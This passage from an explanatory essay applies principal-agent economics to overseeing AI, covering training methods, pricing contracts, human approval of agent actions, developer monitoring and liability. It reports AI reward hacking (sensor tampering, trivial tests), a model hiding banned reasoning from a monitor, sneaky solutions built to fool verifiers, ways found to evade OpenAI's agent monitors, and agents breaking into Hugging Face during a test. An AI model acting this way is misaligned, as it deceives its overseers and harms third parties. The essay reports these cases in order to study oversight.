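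A principal who relies on agents making independent errors should therefore keep them from copying each other's unchecked work. Catching the first cheat before other agents see it prevents far more loss than that one program would cause.

### Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves

Google DeepMind has tested a way to keep outcome rewards from teaching plans that nobody understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning values an action by everything that follows from it:

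reward now + all expected later rewards

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion, given before anyone sees the results:

reward now + overseer's approval of the step

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets a reward of 0.9 for correct tests, even if they are trivial. The program then gets 0.6 if the tests were thorough and 1.0 if they were trivial. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests, which total 1.9 rather than 1.5. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so it doesn't push the model towards either kind. It could favour thorough tests if the overseer also valued thoroughness.

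Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks, giving both the same rewards.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced | Performance lost with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Trivial tests and poor programs | Programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests | Lower measured reward only |
| Judge loan applications without using nationality | Decisions that depended on nationality | Decisions that didn't | Accuracy that only nationality could provide |
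| Push one block into a hole in a simple grid | Interference with a sensor, to collect the reward twice | One block in the hole | The second, undeserved reward |

In the loan task, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. An agent that obeyed the rule against using nationality and relied on cash flow alone would lose 30 percentage points of accuracy. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality. Ordinary training also included a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model soon stopped triggering the monitor, but its decisions still changed when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality.

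In these tasks, MONA gave up only what the principal didn't want. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to lose something valuable when the best plan looks wrong to the overseer. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Prendergast's model, the loss is the value of letting the agent choose the best project, and it grows with how much more the agent knows than the principal. None of the three tasks was designed to measure this loss.

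An agent trained to consider only the next step could no longer do the grid task once the researchers added enough random error to the overseer's approval judgements. Letting the agent look somewhat further ahead restored its performance without bringing back the interference with the sensor.

Approval also has to come before the results. When the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would finish the loan task, nationality began to influence decisions again. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

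### Paying for answers that people can check

Other experiments aim to make the work easier to inspect. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school math, where training a model only to be right can make its solutions harder to follow. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Repeating this training made the verifier harder to fool.

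People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful model's solutions as training went on, but they got worse at judging the sneaky model's. The helpful model's accuracy rose too, although training for correctness alone might have raised it more. In terms of the audit models, the training raised the detection rate for a cooperative agent and lowered it for a deceptive one, so its value depends on which kind of agent the principal has.

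DeepSeek's models tended to mix languages as they reasoned, which made the reasoning harder to read, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, the reward kept the reasoning in one language and left mathematical performance about the same, but slightly lowered performance on code.

Developers can also use more computing to make a model easier to monitor. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be about as capable, and its longer reasoning gives a monitor a better chance of noticing misbehaviour that actions and final answers alone would not reveal. But it takes more computing to run, and OpenAI calls the extra computing a monitorability tax. The accompanying paper, *monitoring monitorability*, finds that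 reinforcement learning at the scale it studied did not make reasoning materially harder to monitor.

Small models can lose more performance when training makes their reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds only a weak and variable link between how capable a model is and how easy its reasoning is to monitor. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, training on instruction-following made the reasoning highly monitorable but substantially reduced performance.

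Like any other check, the extra computing is worth buying if it prevents losses greater than its cost. Suppose a large model does a task for 10 cents, and a smaller one that reasons for longer does it equally well for 15. Each makes a serious error in 1 percent of tasks, an undetected error costs $100, and the longer reasoning raises the chance of catching an error from 50 to 60 percent. The smaller model prevents an extra 10 cents of losses per task, on average, for 5 cents more computing. If the error rate fell below 0.5 percent, the large model would be the better buy.

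## What buyers and developers of AI now pay to check

AI companies charge for similar work in three ways. Some charge by the token, which is an input, and some charge a flat subscription. Others, especially in customer service, charge for each case the AI resolves, which is an outcome. However they pay, buyers must also decide how much of the work to read.

### Billing by the token

A customer who pays by the token relies on the provider's count. Suppose a customer asks a model to name the world's oldest city, and it answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The customer sees only the word, so the provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and collect twice the fee. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) uses this example to argue for charging by the character, because customers can count characters themselves. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*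 (2025) keeps per-token pricing and proposes a statistical test that an auditor can keep applying as more reports come in. Both papers show that providers have a motive and an opportunity to misreport, but not that any provider does.

Even with an accurate token count, charging by the token would reward long answers, and so would charging by the character. A customer who knows exactly how many tokens a model used still doesn't know whether the task needed that many, or whether a better model would have needed fewer.

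### Paying a share of the result

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, propose paying an AI service a share of the measured quality of its output. The service privately chooses a model and the number of tokens x to spend. Accuracy rises with x but levels off:

q = M·(1 − e^(−kx))

Here M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k is how quickly it gets there. If the service receives a share α of the value of the result and pays c per token, it continues until the next token costs as much as it brings in, which gives

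x = (1/k)·ln(α·M·k/c)

The service uses more tokens when the share is larger. If the better model is worth its extra cost, the service switches to it once the share passes a threshold.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted this curve to small open models. On mathematics problems, one Llama model levelled off at 50 percent accuracy and a larger one at 82 percent. They assumed that the larger model cost four times as much per token. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1 to the client, and a token costs the service half a cent on the smaller model and 2 cents on the larger one. The fitted values, which allow for the tokens each model uses before it can answer anything, give these results.

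| Contract | Model used | Accuracy | Client keeps | Service's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% share, the best one for the small model | Small | 43% | $37 | $3 |
| 37% share, the least that brings in the larger model | Larger | 70% | $45 | $14 |
| Client sees the model and tokens, and pays only their cost | Larger | 78% | $62 | $0 |

The client should offer 37 percent. At 36 percent, the service would switch back to the small model and accuracy would drop to 47 percent. This client would gain up to $17 from being able to watch the service, so paying for results recovers much, but not all, of what the client loses when it can't see the service's choices.

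Sreenivas and Larson also had simple learning programs play both roles. The program playing the service learned to switch models at a share of 41 percent, close to the predicted 37 percent. The experiment involved no real customers and used exam questions with known answers, so the client could measure quality for free.

When measuring quality costs money, the client can save by inspecting only some answers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a scheme in which the client first checks an answer's length, which costs nothing. The client pays 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it. If the answer is short, the client has an expensive model judge it and pays 47 cents if the judgment is favourable. In a test on existing data from three OpenAI models, this scheme left the client 14 percent better off than paying by length alone.

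### Customers who can leave at any time

Customers can usually cancel an AI service at any time, which undermines several ordinary contracts. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a provider that can secretly send a customer's tasks to a cheaper model.

| Payment rule | When it fails | Why the provider prefers the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fee per period | Whenever the customer leaves on a set date | Income is the same and costs are lower |
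| A fee for each success | The customer leaves after the first success | It earns exactly one fee with either model |
| One large payment if every task succeeds | The customer leaves after the first failure | It never earns the payment |

Subscriptions follow the first rule. The second rule fails only if the weaker model is cheap enough. On a benchmark of coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 percent of the time and its older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 percent, but Opus cost 3.36 times as much. If Sonnet costs $1 per attempt, a provider spends an average of $2.00 to reach the first success with Sonnet and $5.51 with Opus, and collects the same single fee either way.

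Velasevic and colleagues prove that under the contract with the smallest maximum payment, the customer pays a fixed sum on leaving if the results so far are at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from the cheap one, and nothing otherwise. With these two models, the provider is paid if it has succeeded in at least 56 of 100 tasks. The cheap model is then never more profitable for the provider than the promised one, however the customer decides when to leave.

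This protection can be expensive. When a customer leaves after one task, using Opus raises the provider's chance of payment by 11 percentage points and costs it an extra $2.36. The payment must therefore be at least $21.45, which gives the provider an average profit of $9.73 on work that costs $3.36. This profit, an agency rent, grows as the two models become harder to tell apart. The provider also goes unpaid 39 percent of the time even when it keeps its promise. A more lenient test would reduce that risk but require a larger payment.

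A second version of the test works even if the customer doesn't know how often each model succeeds, because it needs only the success rate that the provider has promised. The auditor in effect bets against that rate, task by task, and the customer withholds payment if the auditor's winnings grow too large. Velasevic and colleagues tested these contracts on synthetic and benchmark data. They assume that a customer, or a group of customers, has enough bargaining power to set the terms, but most people who use AI accept a listed price.

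### Paying by the resolved case

Some sellers already list prices for outcomes. The software company Intercom charges 99 cents for each conversation that its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom refunds the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

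Intercom therefore charges the business 99 cents when a customer gives up in frustration and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If Fin says it has no answer and an employee steps in, Intercom charges nothing. Intercom thus earns more when Fin ends a conversation with a useless answer than when it admits it has none. The terms don't establish that Fin behaves this way, but the business has a reason to read some of the conversations in which the customer stopped replying. Intercom lets it find every conversation it was charged for. If customers had given up in a fifth of the billed conversations, the business would be paying $1.24 for each solved case.

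Other billable outcomes are closer to inputs. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a potential customer meets the buyer's criteria and sends them on, for example to book a sales call. The buyer pays whether or not a sale follows. In April 2026, HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, began charging 50 cents per resolved conversation and $1 per lead that its agent recommends contacting. The agent decides which leads to recommend, so the buyer must still judge whether the leads are any good.

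Outcome prices often come with a fixed fee as well. A Fin plan costs $49 a month and includes 50 resolutions, or 98 cents each. A business with 20 resolutions a month pays $2.45 each, and its bill doesn't change if Fin resolves a few more or a few fewer.

Zendesk, which also sells customer-service software, uses a second AI model to confirm each resolution before charging for it, according to a May 2026 report in Customer Service Manager. This checks the outcome, but Zendesk supplies the second model and gets paid when it approves. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* describes Zendesk's pricing as treating AI as a unit of labour.

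Charging for outcomes is appealing partly because it lets buyers compare AI with human labour. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's managers observe that buyers often know what a human employee costs them per resolved case, and can compare the AI's price with that cost without understanding the AI. They add that this kind of pricing avoids a discussion about the seller's costs and margin.

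All of these examples are sellers' terms or reports about those terms. They show that sellers offer outcome prices for short, frequent tasks whose apparent result arrives within minutes, but not how many buyers choose those prices or how carefully those buyers check the bills.

### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents provide the best evidence on how much users check, because the software records what users approve. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

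Laziness could explain the difference, but so could the fact that plans often need changing while most commands are harmless, which makes checking a command less likely to reveal a problem. A 97 percent approval rate could be right if 97 percent of requests deserved approval.

To test how people respond to a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command, while an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session to about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

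Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and would cost the user $5,000, and reading a request carefully takes 25 cents' worth of time. The table applies the study's detection rates to these figures.

| Who checks | Detection rate | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 17% | 8.5 cents |
| Person, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 2.5 cents |
| Automated check | 89% | 44.5 cents |

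Having a person read the commands is worthwhile only if they would catch at least half of the dangerous ones. The automated check is worth buying at any price below 44.5 cents per command. Each human approval also becomes less valuable as people are asked to approve more actions, because their attention fades.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. They also couldn't expect a bonus for catching a planted error, unlike the reviewers in the scheme that Yin and colleagues propose. Anthropic, which sells the product, also designed the study. The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the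 automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans and stopped charging those users for the extra tokens it needs. Anthropic, as the seller, decides how good this process checking is. It has a commercial reason to provide the check, because agents that stop less often get more work done. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking the check with synthetic examples, and Anthropic's improvements then cut the share of attacks the check missed from 12 to 7 percent.

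### How checking changes with experience

Anthropic's earlier study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Some of the difference may instead arise because people who distrust the product are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

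People were less likely to approve individual steps when tasks were harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic could see some form of human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Claude partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself classified the data behind these figures, and Anthropic can't see any review that happens later in a customer's own systems.

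Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied a later stage, when people decide whether to accept an agent's finished code into a shared project. They followed 400 people who reviewed AI-written code repeatedly in 2025. These reviewers approved 28 percent of proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42 percent in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the first half of the year, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient toward all code.

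Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers have less to say about proposals with fewer faults. The study didn't measure code quality, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog more than slower reading.

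*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers that distinguishes reading the code an agent writes from reviewing the actions it takes. It found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading the code doesn't reveal everything an agent did, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. Only 20 percent of the developers kept or audited a log of the agent's actions.

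Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful about approving actions. Seventy percent of them often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such problem. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard of and how many actions they approved. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did.

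These are self-reports, and the sample isn't representative of developers in general. They do suggest a limit on how much code users will read, since 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Many developers limit the damage errors can do instead of trying to catch more of them. For example, 53 percent restricted what an agent could access. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

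People still supervise much of their other work with AI. Researchers at Stanford University analysed conversations with Claude from April and May 2026 in a programme described by Anthropic (2026). Over half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. The person set the direction in nearly three quarters of them. People usually adapted Claude's output before using it, which shows that they had read it but not that they could have found a mistake in it. In a separate Anthropic survey of its own staff, most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

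### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to a perfect measure of the outcome. If someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, and mathematicians only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents spent 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People can know that the final proof is correct without reading everything those agents tried.

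A correct proof may still leave out much of what mathematicians want. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that solving problems is a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. This is a multitask problem in which the measured task, solving problems, has become much easier. When people had to understand a problem to solve it, a solution was good evidence of understanding, but AI can now produce a proof without people gaining that understanding.

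STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee introduced the requirement because, according to *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee also limits each author to five papers and publishes submissions with their authors' names. The conference listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous meetings.

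The video moves some of the work of checking from reviewers to authors. Jensen and Meckling would call this bonding, because the agent spends its own time to reassure the principal. As the committee intends, the video takes little effort from an author who understands the proof and more from one who must first learn it. But an author could read out an AI-written explanation, so the video is weaker evidence of understanding than answers to an expert's questions would be.

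### Developers watching their own models

A developer has more reason than any single user to inspect a model, because one flaw can affect every copy. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI reports that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

This coverage is recent. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), from the evaluation group METR, describes an outside test of OpenAI's monitoring. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system as it stood in July. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, and reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the test began. OpenAI's statement covers how much it now monitors, but not what share of misbehaviour the monitors catch.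 Measuring that share requires tests like METR's, and only the developer can grant the access they need.

### Liability and checking by law

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation in August found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, which is closely related to reward hacking. Hugging Face was not a party to the test, so no contract between OpenAI and its customers would have made OpenAI take the platform's losses into account.

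California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). This argument resembles Shavell's negligence rule, so the court would have to judge the developer's process. That may be hard when the developer knows far more than the court about which safeguards would have worked.

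The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would rely more on outcomes. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If developers were liable no matter how careful they had been, the rule would work like Shavell's strict liability. A court would need to establish what the model did and whether anyone intended it, but not whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. However, the damage from a large enough accident could exceed the assets of even a very rich company.

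The draft also provides for process checking by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, to give evaluators time to find faults before they are passed on.

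Such laws would make developers buy checks they might otherwise skip because other people bear part of the losses. The laws would also apply to rivals, so a developer would not fall behind by checking carefully. However, *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

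Government evaluators would also be agents, with their own reasons to delay or approve. An evaluator that could block a training run might be too cautious, like the procurement monitors in Punjab, or too lenient if it relied on the developer to explain what it was examining. As of early December 2026, the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.
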